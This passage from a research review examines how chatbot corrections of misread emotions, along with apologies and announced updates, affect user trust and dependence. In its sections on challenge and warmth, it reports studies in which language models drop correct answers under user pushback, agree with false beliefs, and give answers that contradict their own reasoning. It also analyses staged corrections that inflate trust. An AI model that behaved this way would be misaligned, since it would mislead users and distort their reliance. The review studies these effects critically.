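Before the last ten trials, one group saw no message. The others read an apology, a denial, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the developers had updated the model. The announcement came with a six-second pause to make it believable, but the researchers had scripted all the labels and there was no model to update.

Accuracy rose from 20% to 80% in every group, but people who were told about an update ended with trust about 0.7 points higher than people who got no message, after adjusting for earlier trust. Their trust also ended above its level in the first ten trials, though this comparison comes from a chart rather than a statistical test. People who saw the same improvement without a message regained only part of their trust, so the extra trust came from the announcement.

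The other messages were less effective. The apology worked significantly better than the denial, but the paper reports no significant advantage over saying nothing. The promise did about as well as silence, and the denial did worst. One participant said that a promise from a machine wasn't authentic, and another assumed that the system had already been doing its best.

An emotion-reading chatbot could similarly tell a user that it has adjusted how it reads their messages. If Pareek and colleagues' result carries over, saying this might raise trust whether or not the chatbot had changed anything.

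### Why a correction might raise trust

Several explanations could account for these results, some with better evidence than others. The first is that people take a correction as a sign of honesty. Participants in Sen and Lee's self-correction group said so, and some of Pareek and colleagues' participants thought the image classifier was deceptive when it denied obvious mistakes. But this evidence comes from people's own accounts of their trust, and neither experiment varied how honest the system seemed while keeping everything else the same.

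People may also blame the error on missing information rather than a lack of ability. Attribution theory, which concerns how people explain behaviour, predicts that a mistake does less damage if its cause seems temporary or external. One of Drew's users thought Drew had believed the false claim but was willing to check it. An announced update may work similarly because users can blame the model it replaced.

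Findings conflict on whether robots should take the blame for their errors. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes experiments in which robots regained more trust by apologising and accepting responsibility than by denying it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation task in which blaming external factors worked best. A study by Kim and Song, cited by Pareek and colleagues, may reconcile these results, because human-like agents did better when they blamed themselves and machine-like agents when they blamed circumstances. If so, a warm, conversational chatbot should accept the blame for misreading a user's emotion, even when the cause was a short message with few clues.

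Of these explanations, the researchers directly measured only human likeness. In a statistical analysis by Bluvstein and colleagues, the increase in humanness accounted for the increase in helpfulness. But participants gave both ratings after seeing the same messages, so a favourable overall impression could have raised both. And in the live chat, humanness rose by 0.72 points while helpfulness barely changed.

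Another explanation, from Bluvstein and colleagues, is that someone who fixes a slip must be paying attention to the conversation and must care how they come across. This fits their finding that uncorrected errors had no effect, but they didn't measure whether the agent seemed attentive. The agent also marked the right word with an asterisk, as people do when typing, and that alone might have made it seem human. Pauses without edits, which could also suggest careful thought, got the lowest ratings in Zhou and Hu's pilot.

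Users seem more likely to feel that a chatbot is paying attention when it corrects an emotion label than when it corrects a spelling mistake. If it changes "angry" to "exhausted" after reading about a fourteen-hour shift, the user can see that it used something they told it. PAIR's users valued its follow-up questions for much the same reason.

Finally, people may believe the system is learning. One participant said Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", although the script contained both the error and its correction from the start. Pareek and colleagues provide the best experimental evidence for this explanation, because they varied the claim of improvement while keeping accuracy the same across groups. But in Honeycutt and colleagues' face-detection experiment, believing the system was learning made no significant difference to trust. Their system kept making errors at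 a constant rate, whereas the image classifier's announcement came just before a sharp improvement. People may believe a claim of learning only when the next few answers seem to support it.

### What an apology adds

Chatbots often add an apology to a correction. *AI Apology* (2024), a critical review, finds that recovering trust is the most common aim of research on apologies by AI systems, and that the effects are mixed.

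In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of apology people prefer. Their 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a woman named Alice. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to Alice, who liked solving problems. Alice objected each time, so the corrections were user-prompted. Participants then chose between two apologies, each followed by the same satisfactory answer. The apologies were rote (only "I'm sorry"), explanatory (giving a cause), or empathic (describing how the error might have affected Alice).

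People preferred the explanatory apology overall and in the case of the reservation. They preferred the empathic apology for the biased career advice, where the explanatory one attributed the bias to stereotypes in the training data, which some people saw as an excuse. They showed no clear preference in the case of the invented citation. About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, while 12% of those who rejected one objected to excuses or shifted blame.

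The apology people prefer doesn't necessarily restore more trust. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with failed robot deliveries, most participants preferred the adapted apology, but follow-up tests showed no significant difference in trust between the two apologies.

The explanatory style would suit many misread emotions. If the chatbot says "I took your short sentences for anger," the user learns what went wrong and has something to check, provided the system did reach its reading that way. An empathic apology such as "I'm so sorry, that must have been frustrating" is riskier because it contains another emotion inference, which would be a second error if the user was only amused.

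### A robot coach that kept apologising

In *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You*, Axelsson, Spitale and Gunes (2024) tested that kind of empathic repair in conversations about people's lives. Twelve employees of a technology consultancy did one short well-being exercise a week for four weeks with a child-like robot. The exercises had them recall, for example, moments when they had felt grateful. In each session, the researchers had the robot make two mistakes on purpose, either interrupting the person or staying silent for 12 to 18 seconds when it should have replied.

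For half of the participants, the robot apologised, gave a technical explanation such as a faulty microphone, and said it was trying to do better. For the other half, it also asked how the mistake had made them feel. A language model classified each answer as positive, neutral or negative. If the answer was negative, the robot repeated the emotion back and reassured the person. The repair for this group therefore included emotion inference, but the study didn't measure its accuracy.

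Trust declined over the four weeks in both groups. Some users appreciated the repairs at first but later found them less genuine, and one said the explanations felt like "excuses". That suspicion was justified, because the researchers had planned the mistakes. On average, the empathic group rated the robot somewhat higher for understanding their feelings (2.5 out of 5, against 1.5) and found the mistakes less irritating. Both groups gave the same average rating, 3.17, for how well the robot repaired its mistakes.

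With six people in each group, those differences could easily be due to chance. All twelve had dealt with an error-prone robot coach in an earlier study, and in both groups the coach made deliberate mistakes, so the decline in trust may reflect the mistakes, the repetitive repairs or both.

In a later workshop, ten of the users discussed 12 examples of robot mistakes and could choose more than one way for the robot to respond to each. They chose a brief apology 48 times, doing nothing 32 times, an empathic repair 15 times, instructions for the user 10 times and a technical explanation 6 times. They thought a repair was worthwhile only if the mistake had disrupted the session more than the repair would. They wanted more empathy after serious or repeated interruptions, particularly in the middle of a personal story. Axelsson and colleagues had expected the empathic style to be better in general,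 as had the professional coach who helped them. The coach later pointed out that human coaches rarely make such mistakes, so clients don't hear the same apology every week.

A chatbot's apologies could easily lose their effect in the same way. If it misreads a user's arousal several times a week, a warm correction each time might soon sound scripted. For a minor misreading, the robot coach's users would probably prefer the chatbot to drop the wrong word and carry on.

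### Repeated failures

Other robot research finds that repairs lose their effect. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) summarises a box-sorting experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot's trustworthiness never fully recovered after three errors, whether it apologised, denied fault, explained itself or promised to improve. *When Robots Say No* points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so there may not have been enough time to rebuild trust before the next one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a robot that keeps failing than of whether they would forgive one that had failed three times and then worked properly.

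According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, trust falls further when a robot breaks a promise than when it has used a simpler repair. No current chatbot can reliably keep a promise like "I'll read you better from now on", because these systems often misjudge arousal.

Apologies may also restore some kinds of trust better than others. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) studied a robot that made mistakes while delivering objects and gathering information. After the robot apologised, people's trust in its communication recovered strongly, their trust in its competence partly, and their trust in its decisions only modestly. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give it another task. Communication and competence are harder to separate in a chatbot, because its task is conversation.

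### Misunderstanding as part of understanding

Psychotherapists have a serious argument that a good correction can do more than undo the damage of a misreading, which is the most we have considered so far. They see working through a misunderstanding as how therapist and patient come to understand each other. A therapist who guesses a patient's feeling correctly may only have been lucky. One who guesses wrong, notices the patient withdraw and asks about it can learn what the patient actually meant, and the patient learns that it is safe to object.

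Therapists call a strain in their relationship with a patient a *rupture*. The patient may go quiet, change the subject or complain that the therapist doesn't understand. In 2018 Catherine Eubanks, Christopher Muran and Jeremy Safran combined 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found that patients tended to do better when they and their therapists had resolved their ruptures. The correlation was 0.29, equivalent to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect in psychology.

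That figure is mostly evidence that resolved ruptures are better than unresolved ones. There is less evidence that a rupture followed by a repair is better than no rupture. In 2004 William Stiles and colleagues studied 79 people receiving therapy for depression and identified 17 whose relationship with the therapist had dipped briefly and then recovered. These 17 tended to improve more than the others.

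Neither finding shows that the repair caused the improvement. Patients who are already recovering may find it easier to make up after a disagreement. If skill at repair were the cause, training therapists in it should help their patients. But in the 2018 analysis, the correlation between such training and patients' outcomes was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Many ruptures also concern the goals or methods of therapy rather than a misread feeling.

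Arman (2026), in *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance*, extends the argument to chatbots. Arman objects to the usual design, in which a system detects an emotion and mirrors it, and describes misunderstanding as one of empathy's "working materials". On this account, an empathic system anticipates how its interpretation will diverge from the user's and keeps the gap within limits, without trying to eliminate it. The limit changes from turn to turn:

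new limit = old limit + η × (σ − σ*)

Here σ is how much the gap has varied over the last few turns, σ* is its target, and η sets how quickly the limit adapts. When the system predicts that the gap will exceed the limit, it starts a repair, for example by asking a clarifying question. If a chatbot overestimates someone's anger by the same amount in every turn, the gap hardly varies, so the limit tightens and the chatbot soon asks. If its errors vary widely in size, the limit widens and the chatbot is slower to ask, which seems strange when the conversation is confused.

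Arman tested the rule in two computer simulations that added noise to existing dialogues, and it didn't outperform a fixed limit in either. In both simulations, repair made the system less accurate at retrieving information when there was little noise, and helped preserve the general meaning only when there was a lot of noise. Arman therefore presents the rule as a way of thinking about empathy and doesn't claim that it works as a control method. The simulations had no human users, so they provide no evidence about trust. But the results are consistent with the view of the robot coach's users that repairing a small misunderstanding can do more harm than leaving it alone.

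The comparison with therapy works best when the correction produces new understanding. A chatbot that asks about the fourteen-hour shift and finds out that the user is dreading the next one comes closer to what a therapist does than one that only repeats the user's word, "tired".

### Are people happier after a repaired failure?

Marketing researchers have spent decades testing a similar claim, the *service recovery paradox*, which holds that customers can end up more satisfied when a company fixes a problem well than if nothing had gone wrong. A hotel guest who gets a better room after a booking error might leave happier than a guest whose booking was right. These studies cover lost bookings and billing errors rather than misread emotions, but they include the comparison with an error-free experience that Sen and Lee's experiment lacks.

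In a 2007 meta-analysis, Celso Augusto de Matos and colleagues found that customers were more satisfied, on average, after a well-handled failure than after no failure. They found no such effect on customers' intentions to buy again, their recommendations to others or the company's image. A good recovery may therefore please customers without making them more inclined to rely on the company.

Individual studies disagree more sharply. Michael McCollough, Leonard Berry and Manjit Yadav found in 2000 that airline passengers were less satisfied after a failure than after none, even when the recovery was excellent. In 2008, Stefan Michel and Matthew Meuter studied almost 12,000 bank customers and did find the paradox, but only when the recovery was exceptionally good. Such cases were rare, and the gain in satisfaction was small.

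A company can also offer a refund or a better room, so a customer may be happier because they received something extra. A chatbot that misreads an emotion can usually offer only words, which makes the paradox less likely. But much of what the user wanted was to be understood, and a good correction can provide some of that.

In 2002, James Maxham and Richard Netemeyer published a study that followed customers who had complained more than once. Customers could rate a company more highly after it handled one failure well, but not after a second failure, even if the company handled that one well too. A chatbot that misreads its user every few evenings would make its second misreading within about a week.

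## How much trust a visible correction deserves

Whether people trust a system too much after it corrects itself depends on how much a correction ought to count in its favour. A short calculation gives a standard. Suppose a system reads a user's emotion and sometimes revises the reading. Let *a* be the chance that the first reading is right, *d* the chance that the system revises a wrong reading, *c* the chance that this revision is right, and *f* the chance that the system revises a reading that was already right. Then

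final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)dc

The first part covers right readings that the system left alone, and the second covers wrong readings that it replaced with right ones. With a = 0.6, d = 0.5, c = 0.6 and f = 0.1, 100 readings turn out like this:

| First reading | What the system did | Readings | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left it alone | 54 | Right |
| Right | Revised it | 6 | Wrong |
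| Wrong | Revised it correctly | 12 | Right |
| Wrong | Replaced it with another error | 8 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Left it alone | 20 | Wrong |

Final accuracy is 66%, six points higher than if the system had never revised anything. But only 12 of the 26 revised readings are right (46%), compared with 54 of the 74 unrevised ones (73%). Someone who sees "angry" change to "exhausted" should have less confidence in "exhausted" than in a reading the system never changed, unless they can tell from their own feelings that it fits.

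Revising can also lower accuracy. In *Room to Reconsider*, a study of language models answering exam questions, Lee (2026) derives a break-even rule. In the symbols used here, revising raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy, *a*, is below dc/(dc + f), which is 75% in the example. A system that started at 80% and revised in the same way would drop to 78%.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent formula for language models and reports that fixing more errors tended to mean spoiling more right answers. When Llama 3 8B, a small and long outdated model, was prompted to be more critical, it fixed 49% of its wrong answers instead of 29%, but it also abandoned 32% of its right answers instead of 9%. A company could make a chatbot look more attentive in the same way. If *d* rose to 0.8 and *f* to 0.3 in the example, users would see the system revise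 half of its readings, but final accuracy would fall from 66% to 61%.

If the rates stay constant, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes, further rounds of revision raise accuracy in the original example from 66% to 70% and then 72%, but never above 75%.

### What a user can learn from one correction

Users don't know these probabilities and have to estimate them from what they see. A correction reveals a mistake, so it gives them reason to think the system's first readings are less accurate, and its ability to catch errors better, than they had assumed.

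Suppose a user thinks *a* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.5, and knows that *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0. The better system corrects itself on 10% of readings (0.2 × 0.5) and the worse one on 25% (0.5 × 0.5), because it makes more mistakes. After one correction, the probability that the user has the better system falls from 0.5 to 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29. The accuracy they should expect from first readings falls from 0.65 to about 0.59.

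Suppose the user knows *a* but thinks *d* is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.1. A system with *d* = 0.8 produces eight times as many corrections as one with *d* = 0.1, so seeing one correction raises the probability that *d* = 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The change is larger here only because the two possible values are further apart. The calculation assumes that the system never revises a right reading. If *a* = 0.6, the system revises right readings with probability *f* = 0.1, and the user can't tell whether the revision was needed, the probability rises only to 0.79.

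A user who is unsure about both *a* and *d* has to weigh evidence that the system catches errors against evidence that it makes them. With the same possible values, c = 0.6 and f = 0, one correction should raise the final accuracy they expect by about two percentage points, to 77%. If they were unsure only about *a*, their expected final accuracy should fall from 75.5% to 71%. The right amount of extra trust varies between users, but a large increase after one correction is hard to justify unless the user had serious doubts about whether the system could catch its errors.

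When users already know that "you sound angry" is wrong before the system corrects it, the correction can only count in the system's favor. It's reasonable for them to trust the system more than if it had left the error alone. So if people in an experiment prefer a system that corrects its errors to one that doesn't, that isn't evidence that they trust it too much.

This holds only if corrections come from a real ability to catch errors. If a designer scripts the poor error-catcher to show corrections as often as the good one, a correction gives the user no evidence about which system they have, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

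### When the user supplies the answer

When the user supplies the answer, a correction is weak evidence of a system's skill. In the formula, a system that copies a truthful user has d = 1, c = 1 and f = 0, so its final accuracy is a + (1 − a), or 100%, whatever its initial accuracy *a*. Even a system that had never read an emotion correctly would look perfect after every such exchange and would seem to have learned.

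An objection that doesn't name the correct emotion, such as "I'm not angry", is a slightly better test because the system's next reading gives some evidence about *c*. It gives no evidence about whether the system would have detected the error without the objection.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested how supplying an answer in a follow-up message affects language models' answers to factual questions. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Some messages only asked the model to answer again or agreed with it, while others supplied either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing did, and supplying a wrong one led the models to abandon many right answers.

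One model, Qwen2.5-7B, had 81 errors that remained after a first request to answer again. Further requests fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording.

Copying the user's answer is a weakness on factual questions, where the user may be mistaken, but a chatbot should usually accept what users say about their own feelings, because their report is the standard. Accepting a correction doesn't show that the chatbot understands the user. Testing whether it has learned would require checking whether its later first readings, made before the user says how they feel, become more accurate. PAIR's users felt that it was learning about them, although its valence errors didn't reliably decline.

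### Giving way under challenge

Sometimes users express doubt without supplying an answer. A system that changes its reading in response can abandon a correct one, which raises *f*. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an early experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which language models reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "are you sure?" and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

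Later models differ too much for one figure to describe them. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave several models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then challenged every answer in two ways.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Right answers abandoned after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
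| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than half of its correct answers when the user only expressed doubt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answers when the user expressed doubt but changed them when the user flatly contradicted it. A test that used only one of these challenges would have produced the wrong ranking of the two models for the other.

Newer models also respond differently to different kinds of challenge. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed the same conversations with and without a line of pushback to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. In one set of questions, the models judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. Across the ten models compared, how far a model moved when the user stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated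 to how far it moved when the user only disputed its answer (average correlation −0.01).

Most of these models shifted much more on stories where their own repeated answers were split. A fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on those stories than on stories where a model always gave the same answer, although Claude Opus 5 didn't shift in either case. Moral judgements aren't emotion readings, but models would probably also give split answers about a few clipped words that could mean anger or tiredness. If so, a challenge could easily change a model's reading, whether or not the reading was right.

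On arithmetic questions, Huang and Zhang could check whether the changed answers were improvements. After a user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points, usually after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, abandoning right answers more often by 16.5 points, and mostly showed no new work. A user who didn't know the answer could easily assume both models had reconsidered.

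The wording of a reply isn't a reliable sign that the model has reconsidered, either. One small model in Lee's study, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but kept most of its correct answers. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, in which a model's written reasoning still supports the correct answer but the answer it gives the user changes to a wrong one.

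The emotional tone of a challenge can also affect how often a model changes its answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that an emotional appeal made a Llama model abandon right answers more often than a simple expression of doubt did, while a Qwen model showed the reverse. Overall, both models abandoned more than 40% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only 12.5% to 14% of their wrong ones.

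Making a model resist pressure can also make it reject good corrections. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 right and wrong hints about 500 maths problems. With standard self-correction methods, the model accepted every right hint and about 8% to 11% of the wrong ones. A stricter method that checked the reasoning blocked all the wrong hints but also rejected 12% of the right ones. That may be acceptable in maths, where the model can work out the answer again, but a chatbot that rejected 12% of users' truthful statements about their own feelings would infuriate them.

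### Warmth and false beliefs

Designers often want chatbots that discuss feelings to be warm, but training for warmth may make them more likely to agree with users who are wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on 1,617 conversations with replies rewritten in a warmer style. They then tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they said they were sad.

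Models trained on the same conversations with cold, neutral replies did about as well as the original models or better. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore attribute the extra errors to warmth, but acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and one version of the training kept the original replies. That version often did as much damage as the warm one. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% after either version. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

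Their other results don't rule out some harm from warmth. When they used training examples that matched the tests better, Llama 3.1 8B kept its score on misconceptions, but the warm versions of all three models still did worse on a test of honesty under pressure. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. Versions that used a warm tone only for emotional subjects scored higher than the uniformly warm ones in every case. This second round had no neutral version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop warmth caused.

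Their sycophancy test couldn't have revealed much harm either, because the original models already agreed with the user's stated view about 94% to 96% of the time. Misplaced warmth probably reduces accuracy, though by less than a comparison with the untrained model suggests. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that the link between an agreeable persona and sycophancy varied widely across 13 small open models.

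These tests used facts rather than misread emotions, but emotional conversations often contain both. A user who says "I'm not tired, I'm hurt, because everyone at work hates me" has reported a feeling, which the chatbot should accept, and made a claim about other people, which it can't confirm. A warm chatbot might correct its reading of the emotion and endorse the claim in the same sentence. Both could easily make the user feel better understood.

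### Correcting errors without outside help

A system that initiates a correction must first find its own mistake. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models couldn't yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had newer models answer a question and then review their answer without being told if it was right. They found that whether self-correction helped depended on the task.

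The models improved most on logic puzzles in which they could check a solution against stated conditions. On these, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 76% to 94%. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so the review did not improve its score. Gemini 3 Pro started at 84% on those questions and gained only one point.

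Across a range of reasoning tasks, the gains tended to be larger on those that AI judges had rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65). They were negligible or negative on tasks with little to check and little to reason about, such as recommending films. Inferring emotion from a short message is probably more like recommending films than solving logic puzzles, because the message contains no conditions that would rule out "angry".

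Lee's results are more encouraging, but they depend heavily on how long the model's reply can be. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", a small model, Qwen3-4B, fixed 12% of its wrong answers with replies limited to 96 tokens (word fragments). With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8% to 14%. Its accuracy was 5.7 points higher after the challenge than before.

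Tran found that challenging models without giving them an answer fixed very few errors. Two differences from Lee's study may explain this. Tran's questions were open, whereas Lee's had four options, so a model that dropped one had only three left. Some of Tran's follow-ups also asked for a brief answer, which would have left the models little room to reconsider.

When a chatbot changes "angry" to "exhausted" after the user mentions a fourteen-hour shift, it is relying on new information from the user, even though the user never objected to the first label. Such information should help more than rereading the same words, but it doesn't guarantee improvement, as PAIR's arousal estimates showed.

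### A test for inflated trust

A visible correction *inflates trust* if it leads users to act on more of a system's later wrong readings than they would with an equally reliable system that had shown no correction. The systems must be equally reliable because people should rely more on a better one. The definition is based on what users do because they may like a system for correcting itself without acting differently afterward.

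Researchers should also record how often users follow correct readings. If users follow more correct readings and fewer wrong ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they follow more of both, they have become more compliant. Greater compliance may still be an improvement for people who trusted the system too little, so researchers should ask users how many of the next ten readings they expect to be correct and compare their answers with the system's actual accuracy.

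A staged correction can lead users to trust a system too much even when they reason sensibly. After seeing it, they may conclude that the system catches most of its errors, which would be a good reason to believe the readings it leaves alone. Suppose 60% of the system's first readings are right and it never revises a right one. Its unrevised readings are then right 88% of the time if it catches 80% of its errors, but only 62.5% of the time if it catches 10%. A user who has seen a staged correction may expect the higher figure even if the system catches few of its errors.

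None of the closest published comparisons meets the whole test. Sen and Lee had no error-free group, Bluvstein and colleagues measured impressions of the agent, and Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust through ratings and estimates. Pareek and colleagues, who falsely announced an update, come closest to showing inflated trust, but their evidence is also a trust rating, and the announcement didn't correct any particular answer.

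Other studies have better measures but didn't vary correction. Jones and colleagues counted how often people actually switched to a chatbot's wrong answer, but the chatbots they compared had different track records. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of five conditions, a useful design for comparing several kinds of correction. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) counted cases in which people missed an error in a model's reasoning and reported high agreement or trust. People who noticed the error trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted the model about as much as when its reasoning was flawless.

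*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how often users correctly judged a model's answers to be right or wrong, and how often their feedback led to a correct revision. The first measure would be especially useful here because it separates better judgement from greater compliance. However, the chatbot's style could distort the results. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people were more likely to trust a more conversational chatbot even when it gave false information. A fair experiment would therefore have to keep the chatbot's tone and reply length the same for every group.

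### An experiment that could settle the question

Participants would use an emotion-reading chatbot for a week or two and privately record how they felt before each conversation. Researchers would randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | What the user sees | How the correction arises |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Only right first readings in the sessions where the other groups see corrections | There is none |
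| System-initiated | A wrong reading, then a right one | The chatbot revises it after reading more of the conversation, without seeing the private record |
| User-prompted | A wrong reading, then a right one | The user objects |
| Staged | A wrong reading, then a right one | The software looks up the private record, shows an error on purpose and then replaces it |

Final accuracy would have to be the same in every group. Researchers could run the self-correcting chatbot first, measure how often its final readings matched the private records, and choose readings for the other groups to match that rate. Some people in the user-prompted group wouldn't object to a wrong reading, so the chatbot could ask everyone "Is that right?" after a mixture of right and wrong readings, and researchers could replace some wrong readings in other sessions to offset the errors that remained. They would also have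 to keep everyone in the analysis, because the people who object may be less trusting to begin with.

In the second phase, every group would receive equally accurate readings, with no further corrections. If 13 of 20 readings were to be right, the software would use the private records to make the other seven wrong. Most of these errors should concern arousal, since users are likely to overlook them. After each reading, the chatbot would suggest an activity to match the reading and offer an alternative. If someone had recorded feeling tired but chose an exercise for calming anger because the chatbot called them angry, they would have relied on a wrong reading.

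If people in the system-initiated group followed more wrong readings than people in the no-error group, that would mean visible correction had inflated their trust. A similar increase in the staged group would mean that the appearance of a correction was enough to inflate trust, even when the chatbot couldn't catch its errors. An increase in the user-prompted group would suggest that people mistake the chatbot's agreement with them for insight. The corrections could also reduce reliance, as they should if users mainly learn that the chatbot's first readings are often wrong.

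If people followed 30% of wrong readings without a correction and 40% after one, researchers would need about 350 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each person made one decision. They would need fewer people if each made several. They would also have to tell participants afterwards which readings were deliberately false, because some participants may have started to believe them.

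## How misreadings and corrections bear on dependence

Dependence takes longer to develop than reliance on a single reading, and researchers know less about how misreadings affect it. Several teams have followed chatbot users for weeks or months and tracked their usage, attachment and loneliness. None measured how often the chatbot misread users' feelings, so their results can show whether some steps between a correction and dependence are plausible, but not whether corrections make people dependent.

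### Comfort and judgement

People can depend on a chatbot for comfort they would otherwise seek from other people, or they can depend on it to tell them what they feel. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for comfort may well know that they are sad. Someone else may have close friends but be unable to tell whether they are angry with one of them until they ask a chatbot. Misreadings are more dangerous for the second person, who is likely to accept them.

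Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for both kinds in conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion chatbot services Character.AI and Replika. They defined emotional dependence as seeking comfort or support from the AI itself, and emotional deference as giving it authority over emotionally important judgements, such as whether the user was "overthinking" a relationship. Of the 114 chat histories, 16 contained dependence and 13 contained deference. Deference in this sense includes asking whether a reaction was justified, as well as letting a chatbot decide what one feels.

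Nguyen and colleagues also found that 63% of the histories contained at least one of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, but this figure is a poor guide to how common dependence is. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which included asking it for a story about its "life as a spy". Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the behaviours. Where the researchers could date the messages, the typical user's history covered only a few hours, which is too short for dependence to develop.

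### What the measures miss

Many questionnaire items about dependence concern comfort and attachment. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), for example, includes an item about feeling "heartbroken" if the AI couldn't recognise the user after an update. Someone could agree with that item and still know their own feelings well.

Another questionnaire, the LLM-D12, scores "relationship dependency" and "instrumental dependency" separately. One instrumental item, as reprinted in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026), is "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". This comes closer to measuring whether people hand over their judgement, but it covers decisions of any kind. A programmer who no longer writes code unaided could agree with it without ever having discussed a feeling with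 a chatbot.

Existing scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent on AI chatbots. When this group rated the statement "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots", the median answer was the strongest possible disagreement, the same as among everyone else. The group that felt dependent used chatbots more often (several times a day, compared with several times a week), but session length did not differ significantly.

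Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't fit young people's experience. The two sides may also mean different things by dependence. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, and many described handing over schoolwork, plans and decisions. But one used a chatbot to "discover" their emotional state, and questions about missing the chatbot wouldn't necessarily identify this person as dependent.

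Time of use and loneliness are even less specific measures of dependence, since a heavy user may be doing homework and a lonely person may never have opened a chatbot. Transcripts can be more informative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, has criteria for flagging conversations in which the AI passes confident moral judgements instead of helping users clarify their own values. Researchers could use similar criteria to flag confident claims about what the user feels.

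To measure dependence on a chatbot's judgement directly, researchers could ask people to name their feelings without its help, before and after months of use, and record how sure they were. The nearest existing result comes from a survey reported in *The User-In-Context Framework* (Liu and colleagues, 2026). People who were more attached to a chatbot reported higher well-being but a less clear sense of who they were. The survey measured people only once, so it can't rule out that people who were already unsure of who they were became more attached.

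### How a correction could lead to dependence

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they aren't angry, only tired, and explains why. The chatbot adjusts its reading, and the user feels known. The next evening they tell it more, because they don't have to start from the beginning. After a few weeks, the user goes to the chatbot instead of a friend, who might be busy or critical and would need everything explained again.

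No study has followed people through this whole sequence, but participants in *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, January 2026) described parts of it. In the study, 24 people who regularly used generative AI for emotional support kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews. They wrote 92 entries and shared 75 chat transcripts. Seventeen participants said that learning to shape the AI's responses was part of how they came to trust it. One felt "unseen" after a conversation, changed the instructions they had given the chatbot, and felt "more seen" the next time.

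The later steps appear in the interviews too. Eleven people described using AI more often as their trust and feeling of closeness grew. One said that after six months, starting a conversation "kind of happens automatically". All 24 interviewees mentioned convenience, and some didn't want to bother friends or family with their problems. But Volpato and colleagues counted these themes separately, so the totals don't show that any one person went through all the steps in order.

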